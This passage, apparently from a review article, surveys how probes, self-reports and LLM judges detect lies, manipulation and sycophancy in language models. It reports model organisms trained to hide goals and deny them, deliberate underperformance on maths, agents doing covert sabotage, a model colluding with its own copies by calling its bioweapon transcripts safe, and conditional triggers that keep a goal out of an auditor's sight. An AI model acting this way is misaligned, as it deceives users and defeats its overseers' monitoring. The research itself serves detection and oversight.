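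Hollinsworth and colleagues don't wait for the model's answer. They insert "Yes." and "No." in turn, as if the model had written each one, and score both. If the chatbot invented the deadline, "Yes" is a lie and "No" is an admission. The contrast score subtracts one from the other:

contrast = score with the lying answer − score with the truthful answer

Subtracting the "No" score from the "Yes" score helps when the subject of a conversation raises or lowers both. Suppose a chatbot gives honest advice about phone scams, and the probe scores "Yes" at 0.80 and "No" at 0.95. In another conversation the chatbot invents a deadline, and the scores are 0.60 and 0.20. The "Yes" scores alone would rank the honest advice as more manipulative. The contrast scores, −0.15 and 0.40, correctly rank the invented deadline as more manipulative.

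The wording of the question can matter too. With "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", the lying answer is "No", so the subtraction is reversed. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared three questions in a test of AI agents carrying out hidden sabotage tasks. The choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models in the same family with 9 billion or more.

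A question about truthfulness does little to detect a guilt trip that contains no false statement, since "Yes" would be an honest answer. The developer would need another question, such as "Did you try to make the user feel guilty?", and a probe trained for it. Tillman and Mossing used a similar method for harassment and violence. They added questions like "Does the passage contain violence?" and probed the last token before the answer. This worked better than probing without a question, especially when training examples were scarce.

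The model's own answer is a useful baseline for a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues compute how much more probable an admission is than a denial, which requires no training. If a probe does no better than this baseline, there was no benefit in building it.

### Larger probes

A linear probe adds up evidence from each activation separately, so it can't represent a case where one activation signals deception only when another is also high. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) can, because it is a small neural network that processes the activations together before producing a score.

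An attention probe also learns the pooling rule. It computes two numbers for each token, the strength of the evidence and the token's weight, and takes the weighted average. Kramár and colleagues found that these probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts, so they designed a version called MultiMax, in which several scorers each select their highest-scoring token.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also built probes that span layers as well as tokens. Their axial probe is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, which combines information first across tokens and then across layers. Their EFC probe uses the average of the activations and how they vary together over the reply. On a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, their six linear probes have 24,582 parameters in total, the EFC probe about 3.2 million and the axial probe about 7.3 million.

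On held-out examples from the training data, the linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.925 and the axial probe reached 0.998. Part of that gap may come from tuning, because the linear probes did best at the highest learning rate the researchers tried and might have improved at a higher one. A larger probe has more ways to fit a confound, so it needs more varied examples.

### Whose activations the probe reads

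The activations can come from the model that wrote the text or from a proxy model, a different model that only reads the text. The two kinds of probe use the same formula, but they support very different conclusions.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used GPT-4o to simulate conversations in which one speaker tries to persuade another. They then ran Llama 3.2 3B over the text and trained probes on Llama's activations, with about 100 examples per class. One probe classifies the persuader's appeals as logical, emotional or credibility-based. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class, then converts the three sums into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers acknowledge that Llama is a proxy, used for convenience. One test set contains conversations between people, so the writers have no activations to probe.

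A proxy's activations depend on the text and on the proxy's own weights. If two chatbots send the same message about a midnight price rise, and one has invented it while the other is passing on a real one, the proxy computes identical activations for both and its probe gives identical scores. In information theory, this is the data-processing inequality. If Z is what the writer believes, T is the text and H is the proxy's activations, then

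I(Z; H) ≤ I(Z; T)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. Processing the text can't add information about the writer that the text didn't contain. A proxy probe is a white-box detector in the sense that it reads activations, but it knows no more about the writer than a text classifier given the same text. It may still be more accurate in practice, because the proxy has already learned a great deal about language and the probe can manage with few examples.

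The activations of the model that wrote a response are calculated from text, so anyone who has its weights can run it over the same conversation again and get essentially the same vectors. The activations can contain information that the text lacks because they also depend on the weights, which store what the model learned in training, including facts or goals that never come up in the conversation. An exact copy of the model, given the same context, therefore works as well as the original. An earlier version is a less reliable substitute, because later training may have added the goal the developer wants to find.

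For a fair comparison, the probe and the judge also need the same context. The phone chatbot's activations depend on its instructions, which list no price rise. If the probe beats a judge that never saw those instructions, the advantage may come from the instructions rather than the activations.

In Tillman and Mossing's experiments, a version of GPT-4o read passages labelled for harassment, many of which it hadn't written, and factual answers it had generated itself. Whether the model wrote the text makes little difference for detecting harassment, because the evidence is in the text. But when a model writes a wrong answer, its activations could also carry some sign of how confident it was.

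A probe can be trained on text written by other models and still score replies using the activations of the model that wrote them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mostly on conversations that other models had produced, but they ran each conversation through the model they planned to monitor. The probes then scored that model's own replies. The activations therefore come from the monitored model, though whether the training carries over to its replies needs to be tested. A proxy can detect a guilt trip in the phone chatbot's reply, but only the chatbot's own activations could add evidence about whether it believed the midnight deadline was real.

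## What text reveals and what activations reveal

Suppose two phone companies run chatbots built on the same language model. Only the first company has fine-tuned its chatbot (trained it further on new examples) to push the $60 unlimited plan and to deny doing so. Both chatbots have the same instructions, and their conversations with customers match word for word. In each conversation, the customer asks, "Are you trying to sell me the expensive plan?" and the chatbot answers, "No, I just recommend what suits you," which is a lie from the first chatbot but true from the second.

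A detector that reads only the transcript gets the same input both times, so it can score the lie higher only by luck. Over many such pairs, any threshold flags lies and honest answers at the same rate, and the AUROC is 0.5. A more capable judge or a better rubric makes no difference. The activations can differ, though, because fine-tuning changed the first chatbot's weights.

This argument applies only to a single transcript. Someone who asked the first chatbot for advice a hundred times would soon notice how often it recommends the unlimited plan. A probe could still fail, since the activations may differ in ways that have nothing to do with lying.

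### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a response a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one thing the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

- **Context.** The conversation contains clear evidence. If the phone chatbot's instructions list a $15 plan, the chatbot counts as believing that the plan exists.
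- **Neutral questioning.** The model gives one answer under some pressure or incentive and reliably gives a different one without it.
- **Training.** The model could have done well in training only by learning the fact, as when it has learned to pursue a hidden goal.

A falsehood is **contextual** if the transcript itself shows that the statement is false, and **introspective** otherwise. If the phone chatbot says that no plan costs less than $60, that falsehood is contextual. The first chatbot's denial that it is pushing the expensive plan is introspective.

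The transcript here includes the chatbot's instructions and any hidden reasoning, so a judge that sees only the reply can miss a contextual falsehood.

A statement that a model believes is false can also turn out to be true. Suppose the company really does raise its price at midnight but never told the chatbot, which made the deadline up. A judge that checked the new price list would find nothing wrong, even though the chatbot had lied.

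### Training on one kind and testing on the other

Introspective falsehoods are hard to collect because their labels depend on the model. For example, "I have no hidden goal" is true for some models and false for others. A contextual falsehood has the same label whichever model wrote it, so researchers can label it once and use it to train probes for many models. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), from falsehoods whose labels don't depend on the model, then tested whether probes trained on it also detect introspective falsehoods.

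FIBS contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. About 76% of the transcripts start from an existing dataset and add a follow-up question. In one family, the assistant answers a user either truthfully or deceptively, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. The label depends only on that last answer. An assistant that lies and then admits it counts as honest, while one that tells the truth and then claims it was inaccurate counts as dishonest. A probe that detected deception anywhere in the conversation would mislabel many of these examples.

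Another 18% come from families in which the researchers got models to lie through deception games, orders, pressure, and long conversations in which the assistant had already behaved disreputably. The last 6% cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting a software tool's output. The researchers balanced lies against honest answers and controlled for length. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, though they checked the labels against another language model's verdicts.

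The dataset is large but artificial, and only 5.5% of its transcripts contain reasoning.

The probes improved as the researchers increased the training data from about 3,000 transcripts to the full set of 152,980, and AUROC was still rising at the largest size. The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs in which an AI agent may secretly pursue a second task. Variety mattered less than quantity, since drawing 15,000 transcripts from more families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015. The researchers measured these gains only on sabotage by agents, so the gains may not carry over to other lies. With the full training set, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best LLM judge that read the agent's actions without its reasoning.

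### Denials of a hidden goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for introspective falsehoods using eight model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known bad trait. All eight are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model. Each pursues a hidden goal and denies having it when asked. Seven come from Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute.

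Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth, which closely resembles the first phone chatbot. When business customers ask about GPUs, the chips that run AI models, it steers them towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company.

The researchers kept only the lies where the model's hidden reasoning revealed the goal, as evidence that the model was aware of it. They then removed the reasoning, added the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the activations at that question.

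Two of the paper's results are nearly perfect, and they come from different comparisons. In the first, which produced the AUROC of 0.995 mentioned earlier, two models deny having the same goal, but only one is lying. The transcripts had the same structure, so a text judge would have had little or no evidence to tell them apart. But fine-tuning changes a model's activations in many ways, and some changes unrelated to lying could affect a probe's score.

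The second comparison keeps the model the same and changes the question. The researchers asked the Bird Labs model about its own goal, which it falsely denied, and about the other models' goals, which it truthfully denied. The AUROC was 0.997. Differences between models can't explain this score, though the change in the question's subject could. High scores on both comparisons make it less likely that either confound explains the result.

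The table gives the second comparison for all eight models. Each model's recall figures use a threshold that flags at most 2% of that model's honest denials. The "self-report" baseline uses the model's own answer probabilities instead of a probe.

| What the model does and denies | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe recall | Self-report recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers business customers to Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
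| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praises the ideas of Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Makes up citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Favours itself when comparing AI assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
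| Gets English maths questions wrong on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

On five of the eight models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. These are good scores for lies that leave few signs in the text, but the probe still didn't detect them reliably. Its median recall at this threshold was only 40%, so on a typical model it missed more than half of the lies. The table shows results for the axial probe, whose larger architecture hardly helped. Its median AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the linear probes.

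### Asking the model itself

After "Did you respond truthfully?", the self-report score is the log-probability of admitting a lie minus that of denying it:

self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

Asking a model whether it was truthful and comparing the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" can expose a lie even when the model would still answer "Yes". Suppose a lying chatbot gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.10, while an honest one gives them 0.999 and 0.001. Both would answer "Yes", but the log-odds of "No" are −2.2 for the lying chatbot and −6.9 for the honest one, so the lie gets the higher score.

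Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for self-report and 0.908 for the axial probe. Median recall was also nearly the same, at 39% and 40%. But the two methods did well on different models. Self-report was far better on the models that secretly assume the user's gender, while the probe caught six times as many lies from the model that flatters Anthropic researchers.

This result is consistent with the argument about identical transcripts, because the answer probabilities depend on the model's weights, as the activations do, and a judge couldn't work them out from the transcript. The result also shows that the extra information can be found outside the activations. A developer who can ask the model another question and read its answer probabilities may learn about as much as one who trains a probe.

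Self-report depends on how well the underlying model can describe itself. Cooney and colleagues questioned the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about four of the hidden behaviours in the table, none of which it had been trained to show. It falsely reported each behaviour on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two ordinary Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A probe trained or tested on Llama's self-reports would therefore be using some false labels.

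### The limit set by what the model believes

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the Bird Labs model to pursue its goal only when a line in its instructions says the user is on the "enterprise" tier, for business customers. In conversations about GPUs, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 when the line said "enterprise" and in none when it said "free". The model denied having the goal in both cases.

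The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. The 2% rate may be correct by the researchers' definition, because they suggest that a different persona is active with free users and that this persona might be said to believe it has no hidden goal. But the same weights still steer business customers, and a safety auditor who tested the model only as a free user would probably not learn this from the probe.

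The model that deliberately fails at maths may be a similar case. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is "trained to underperform" rather than that it underperforms, and the researchers speculate that this may interfere with the probe. They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It also did worst on the maths model, which is some evidence that the probe isn't the only cause of the poor result.

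When the researchers added an earlier turn in which the model had deliberately got a maths question wrong, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They conclude that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal until it sees an example of the behaviour. But the example also puts a wrong answer in the transcript, which makes the denial closer to a contextual falsehood and would give a text judge more evidence too.

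A model can also say something false without lying. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn to produce the sentence automatically, with no internal sense that it is false. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the Deception Team at FAR.AI, the organisation behind FIBS, raises the same possibility for a model that answers "No" by reflex when asked about its goals. But the team argues that a model that deceives more strategically, lying only when it won't be caught, probably needs to represent the truth somewhere to hide it consistently.

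This makes lie detectors hard to test. To label an answer as a lie, researchers first have to show what the model believes, which Cooney and colleagues point out is itself a form of lie detection. Any test set will therefore favour lies that some existing method can already find.

To find evidence of belief, they kept only answers where the hidden belief appeared in the model's reasoning, then tested whether it also affected tasks outside the training data. For example, they asked the model that secretly assumes its user is a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the two gender models acted on the assumption in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. This shows that the belief affected more than the trained denials, but not that it was active during any particular denial.

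### Why Cooney and colleagues got weaker results

Cooney and colleagues had tested lie detectors on the first seven of these behaviours a few months earlier and found them much less effective. They built 13 models using two versions of Qwen. Their main probe was Did-You-Lie, which reads the answer to a follow-up question.

They first tested ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all their detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Performance dropped on the models trained to lie. The median AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and from 0.91 to 0.75 for the probe based on Apollo Research's method.

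An LLM judge that read the models' reasoning did best on the trained models. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe. But the judge had an advantage, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

In one experiment, they gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its instructions instead of fine-tuning it. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC on the resulting lies was between 0.90 and 0.93, compared with roughly 0.83 on the fine-tuned gender models. The behaviour was the same, but moving the secret from the instructions to the weights turned a contextual falsehood into an introspective one. We would expect the lower AUROC on the fine-tuned models if introspective falsehoods are harder for probes to detect.

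Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe directly with Did-You-Lie on the seven shared behaviours.

| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The model's own answers about which country a city is in | FIBS, mostly written by other models |
| Activations read | One layer, at the answer to "Did you lie?" | Six layers, across the final exchange |
| Honest answers used for comparison | Control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Truthful denials of the other models' goals |
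| Models tested | Versions built on Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Versions built on Qwen 3.6 only |
| Median AUROC | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Part of the gap comes from the probe's architecture. When Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced the axial probe with a linear probe on one of the four deeper layers, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. At the best layer, the architecture accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 difference. The training data, the questions and the choice of models could explain the rest, but the researchers haven't separated their effects.

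The models' reasoning is another possible explanation. In this comparison, the axial probe read each denial with the reasoning still in the context, and that reasoning stated the hidden goal, which makes the lies contextual by the researchers' definition. The main test removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, and the axial probe's median AUROC on the same seven behaviours was then 0.90. That is still well above 0.75, but a fairer estimate of the gap may be closer to 0.15.

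The studies' main measures also differ. Cooney and colleagues focus on balanced accuracy at a strict threshold, set so that each probe flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot responses. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 can still have poor balanced accuracy if most lies score higher than honest answers but fall below the threshold. In the main FIBS test, the axial probe's median recall on the seven behaviours was 37% with about 2% false alarms, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, not far above the 0.65 for Did-You-Lie. The comparison is rough because the thresholds and questions differ, but it suggests that the two studies' results differ less on how many lies a probe would catch in use than their AUROCs imply.

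### When a judge can know the truth

Many false statements are about public facts, not about the model itself. A text judge that knows the facts can catch these statements even when nothing in the transcript contradicts them. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran two tests involving such statements, and both count as introspective under their definition.

The first used politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The questions come from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). No researcher had to train these models to lie. The models also seem to know at least some of the truth, because they sometimes answer correctly. When Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on honesty examples unrelated to these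 subjects, the share of relevant facts they could recover from ten answers rose from 26% to 73%.

All of the FIBS probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Self-report was weaker on the Qwen models, at 0.70 to 0.96. But the test used only clear cases and left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so differences in subject matter may have helped the probes.

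A text judge can detect these falsehoods too, since the researchers used one (Claude Haiku 4.5) to label them. They are concerned about operators who have access only to censored models, which might not flag one another's false claims. But Casademunt and colleagues found that even a censored model can judge its own answers well. When they showed two Qwen3 models their earlier answers as if another model had written them, the models classified the answers almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. Linear probes were about as accurate as this self-classification on one model and less accurate on the other.

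A model that judges its own answers draws on what it knows, as it does in self-report, but a dishonest model can protect itself by giving false verdicts. FAR.AI's Deception Team demonstrated this with a model trained to collude with copies of itself. The model judged the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately, but it always declared its own transcript safe when it had helped with bioweapons.

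The second test is closer to persuasion, because the model argues for an answer it doesn't believe. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then told it that the answer key marked a different option. In one example, a model had consistently chosen C on a question about prehistory. After the hint, it argued for D without mentioning the answer key. The probe then scored the model's reply to "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?"

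On most of the larger models, the axial probe and self-report both had near-perfect AUROC. With a threshold set in advance on FIBS, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies on these models and wrongly flagged at most 7% of the honest answers, whether the reasoning was removed or kept. The linear probes caught at most 42% of the lies when the reasoning was removed. A judge with enough knowledge of the subject to identify wrong answers would probably also have caught many of the lies.

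### Applying this to manipulation

Guilt trips and false urgency are visible in the text, though neither text nor activations show their effect on the customer. A hidden motive is harder to find. "The unlimited plan would suit you" could be honest advice or the result of training to sell that plan. The Bird Labs results suggest that a probe could help, but they cover denials, not recommendations. The researchers asked the model about its hidden goal, for example whether it was supposed to mention a particular company. Customers rarely ask such questions, so the phone company would have to add one after the recommendation and score the answer. It would also need some idea of which motive to ask about.

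A model that sincerely holds the rationale for its manipulative advice may give a deception probe nothing to find.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't target statements that are true but misleading, such as the phone chatbot's line about extra data charges. A judge that sees the full list of plans could detect that the chatbot had left out the $15 plan, but not whether the omission was deliberate.

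A follow-up question might turn the omission into a lie that a probe can detect. FAR.AI's Deception Team suggests asking the model whether it answered as the user would expect if they had full information, then inserting "Yes" as its reply. If the chatbot intentionally misled the customer by leaving out the cheaper plan, that "Yes" would be a lie. The team leaves open whether lie detectors work in practice on answers the model didn't generate itself.

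## Results on persuasion and manipulation tasks

Few studies have tested detectors on persuasion or manipulation itself. They use different tasks and labels, and most test either a probe or a judge, but not both. The direct comparisons of probes and judges cover persuasion in general and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

### Probing persuasive conversations

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes to answer three questions about a conversation: whether the persuader succeeded, what kind of appeal they used, and what the listener's personality was like. The activations came from a proxy model, Llama 3.2 3B. For comparison, the researchers asked Llama the same questions directly, without examples, and also asked GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model.

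The two test sets were DailyPersuasion and PersuasionForGood. DailyPersuasion contains conversations between GPT-powered agents, typically about 10 turns long. GPT-4 labelled whether the persuasion succeeded in each conversation, and its labels agreed well with a manual check of 50 conversations (κ = 0.80). PersuasionForGood contains conversations between people, averaging about 20 turns, in which one person asks the other to donate to the charity Save the Children. Persuasion counted as successful if the listener chose to donate.

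To find when successful persuasion became detectable, the researchers scored the first turn alone, then the first two turns, and so on. In DailyPersuasion, the probe's AUROC stayed low for most of the conversation and reached 1 at the second-to-last turn, around when these listeners make up their minds. In PersuasionForGood, it peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people usually say whether they will donate, and was lower once the conversation turned to logistics and goodbyes. Prompting Llama gave nearly the same peaks at roughly the same turns, so the probe had no clear advantage in accuracy.

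These peaks suggest that the probe mostly responds to the listener's answer. Deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal changed its score a lot. In one conversation, the score drops sharply when the listener says "I just can't see doing that", then climbs again over the last two turns, where the probe misclassifies the speakers wishing each other a good day as successful persuasion.

A detector like this measures whether persuasion succeeded, but manipulation depends on how the persuader tries to persuade. In one failed conversation, the persuader asks about children in need, "why don't you think about them?", and later claims that one of the children is their own. The listener refuses to donate, so the correct persuasion label is negative, although a judge looking for guilt trips could reasonably flag the persuader's messages. If honest facts had convinced the listener, the label would have been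 positive.

Most conversations in both datasets ended in success, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more failed ones to use as negative examples. In PersuasionForGood, a detector could therefore gain some accuracy by telling machine-written conversations from human ones. That can't fully explain the results, because AUROC was highest around the turns where people made their decisions.

The probe for rhetorical strategy comes closer to detecting manipulative cues. It classifies appeals as logical, emotional or credibility-based, though an emotional appeal isn't necessarily manipulative. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly on these labels (κ = 0.33), so the researchers used GPT-4.1-Nano's answers as the reference instead. For each turn, they averaged each method's probabilities across conversations and measured how far that average was from GPT-4.1-Nano's. The probe's average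 was closer than prompted Llama's at most turns.

This result shows only that the probe's average output resembled that of GPT-4.1-Nano. The probe couldn't have outperformed GPT-4.1-Nano, because any disagreement counted against the probe. Averages can also match when the individual answers don't. If the probe labelled the first half of the conversations "emotional" and the second half "credibility", and GPT-4.1-Nano did the reverse, their averages would be identical even though they disagreed on every conversation. Some of GPT-4.1-Nano's labels were also doubtful, since it labelled the opening turns mostly as emotional appeals, possibly because it classified greetings that way.

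The researchers compared each method's personality estimates with the listeners' scores on five standard traits. The probe was slightly better than the other methods on extraversion and worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness. In one conversation, the probe's agreeableness score fell when the listener asked a clarifying question, so it may have misclassified curiosity as resistance.

### Giving a judge a more honest answer to compare

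*But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) introduces JUSSA (Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives), a method that shows the judge a more honest answer from the same model alongside the original. A judge that sees only the phone chatbot's original answer has nothing to compare the midnight deadline with. If the judge could also see a more honest answer from the chatbot, the missing deadline would stand out.

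JUSSA gets the honest alternative by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. The researchers fitted one vector per dataset, each from a single example. They took a prompt designed to provoke a dishonest reply, x, and an honest reply to the same question, y. They then adjusted the vector v to minimise

L(v) = −Σ log p(yₖ | earlier tokens of y, x, v)

which makes the honest reply more probable even under the provoking prompt. The model being judged, Gemma 2 2B, answered each question with and without steering. The judge rated both answers from 1 to 10, but only the rating of the unsteered answer counted. JUSSA therefore needs access to the model's activations, even though the detector itself reads only text.

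The first test measured sycophancy. Gemma commented twice on each of 300 poems, once after a request to answer objectively and once after the user wrote "I really like the poem". The table shows how GPT-4.1-nano rated the second reply relative to the first.

| What the judge saw | Rated more sycophantic | Tie | Rated less sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply at a time | 42.3% | 57.0% | 1.0% |
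| One reply and its steered alternative (JUSSA) | 76.7% | 20.7% | 2.7% |
| Both replies together | 88.7% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from breaking ties. If each tie counts as half, as it does in AUROC, the judge's score still rises substantially, from 71% to 87%. But JUSSA also raised the average rating of the replies to the objective prompt from 1.57 to 3.53, while the average for the other replies rose from 2.46 to 6.00. An operator who switched to JUSSA without raising the alarm threshold would probably get more false alarms.

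For manipulation, Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 520 questions, 40 for each of 13 categories. The categories include false urgency, emotional manipulation, cherry-picking and strategic omission. Each question came with one prompt meant to produce an honest answer and another meant to produce a manipulative one.

The researchers first showed judges both answers, and in most categories the judges could usually tell them apart. With false urgency, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the provoked answer a higher manipulation score in every pair, but GPT-4.1-nano did so in only 57.5% of pairs. Both judges did worse on false dichotomies, which present two options as the only ones, at 42.5% and 35%. Some of the figures are low because the supposedly honest answer sometimes contained the same tactic.

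JUSSA raised the average manipulation score of both kinds of answer, but much more for the provoked answers. With both judges, the score nearly doubled for answers that subtly promoted AI assistance as the best solution. Scores also rose sharply for answers that falsely implied a consensus. The paper reports these results as average scores, without an overall detection rate or AUROC, so we can't tell how many more manipulative answers JUSSA would catch at a fixed false-positive rate.

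The experiment also compares having a steered alternative with having none. Asking the model to answer honestly might produce an equally useful comparison without changing its activations. The manipulation was all prompted, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave for future work the case of a model that manipulates without being prompted to, which is harder for an auditor.

### Detecting dark patterns in live chats

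Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog in real conversations between GPT-4o and 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation. They instructed GPT-4o to use a dark pattern at 10 of each participant's 28 turns. One instruction was to describe one hotel warmly in several sentences and a competing hotel in a single plain sentence.

GPT-4o generated the wording, so a scripted dark pattern might not appear as planned. Two researchers checked a sample of 150 turns without knowing which were scripted. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 scripted turns, and 40 of these were the same turns. Each also found one in 2 of the 99 turns that were supposed to be neutral. Harmful advice was the clearest category, and both researchers confirmed all 12 cases.

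During the experiment, the judge averaged about 4.4 false alarms and 1.3 misses per participant, measured against the script. It therefore caught about 87% of the scripted patterns but flagged about 25% of the neutral turns, compared with 8% (5 of 60) in the test used to select it. About a third of its alerts were on turns with no scripted pattern. A few of those turns may have contained unplanned dark patterns, but human coders found these in only 2% of neutral turns, so most of the alerts were probably mistakes. The share of false alerts would probably be higher in ordinary use, where dark patterns are likely to be rarer.

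The participants were far worse than the judge at detecting manipulation. They could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% of them flagged none of the scripted dark patterns.

The alerts still changed what people did. Without the tool, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations that came with a dark pattern. With alerts they could dismiss, they followed 53.7%. When they had to type a response to each alert, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other groups. Each group had only 30 people. The measure covers only these recommendations, so it doesn't show whether false alarms also led people to reject good advice.

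### Probes against judges on sycophancy

Sycophancy overlaps with manipulation, since flattery can be used to influence someone and agreeing with a false claim can strengthen their belief in it. But a model may also agree by default, without aiming to influence the user.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They began with neutral replies to users who had described themselves and asked a multiple-choice question, often about politics. A model then rewrote each reply three times to make it more sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction. The detectors classified replies as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting.

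The probes used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation vector into many features (65,536 here), of which only a few are active at once. One probe used all the features, and another used only those that rose steadily with each rewrite. The judges were two Gemini models, which were given a definition of sycophancy and, in the versions shown here, examples. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would score about 33%.

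| Detector | Main dataset | Non-US policy | Office scenarios | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.8% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Probe on all features | 98.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Probe on selected features | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Much of the probes' large lead may come from the label "neutral". When Gemini 2.5 Flash separately rated the replies from −10 (extreme rejection) to 10 (extreme sycophancy), the neutral ones averaged 6.0. A judge that classified both extremes perfectly but called every neutral reply sycophantic would be 66.7% accurate, which is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Flash's ratings also followed the rewrite levels closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

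The judge could apparently distinguish degrees of sycophancy, but its threshold for calling a response sycophantic differed from the researchers'. The probes learned the researchers' threshold from labelled examples. A text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison, but Bohacek and colleagues don't report one.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) compares probes with a trained text classifier at finding the sentences in a model's reasoning that commit it to a user's wrong answer. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggests the wrong answer to a question about tectonic plates. The model first favours the right answer, then mentions the tsunami and switches to the user's.

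To label a sentence, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. He labelled the sentence sycophantic if the share of correct final answers was much lower after it. The labels therefore didn't depend on human judgements about what sycophancy looks like. The test used only questions that the model usually answered correctly without pressure from a user.

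The text classifier used only word frequencies. The table shows balanced accuracy when a sentence had to change the share of correct answers by at least 20 percentage points to count.

| Model | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The probe was much better on Llama, about level on the Qwen models and clearly worse on Falcon. With a stricter cut-off of 50 points, it led on both Qwen models by 3 to 5 percentage points. Falcon combines a transformer with a different kind of network. Duszenko suggests that the information the probe missed is in the part it didn't read, though the experiments don't test this.

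Word frequencies are a weak baseline for text detection. An LLM judge that read the whole reasoning might have beaten both methods, but Duszenko used one only to check whether final answers were correct.

A sycophancy probe can also score highly by detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use conversations in which a professor states a belief and the assistant either agrees or gives a different answer. The reply is sycophantic only if the assistant agrees with a false claim. To prevent the probe from learning only agreement, they included cases where the professor is right and the assistant honestly agrees, which make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples.

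Even so, a probe that detected only agreement would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on data with that mix, without any information about whether the assistant believed the claim. It would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of honest replies that disagree and tie them with the other 29%, which gives 0.71 + 0.29/2. Comparing sycophantic replies only with honest replies that agree would remove this shortcut.

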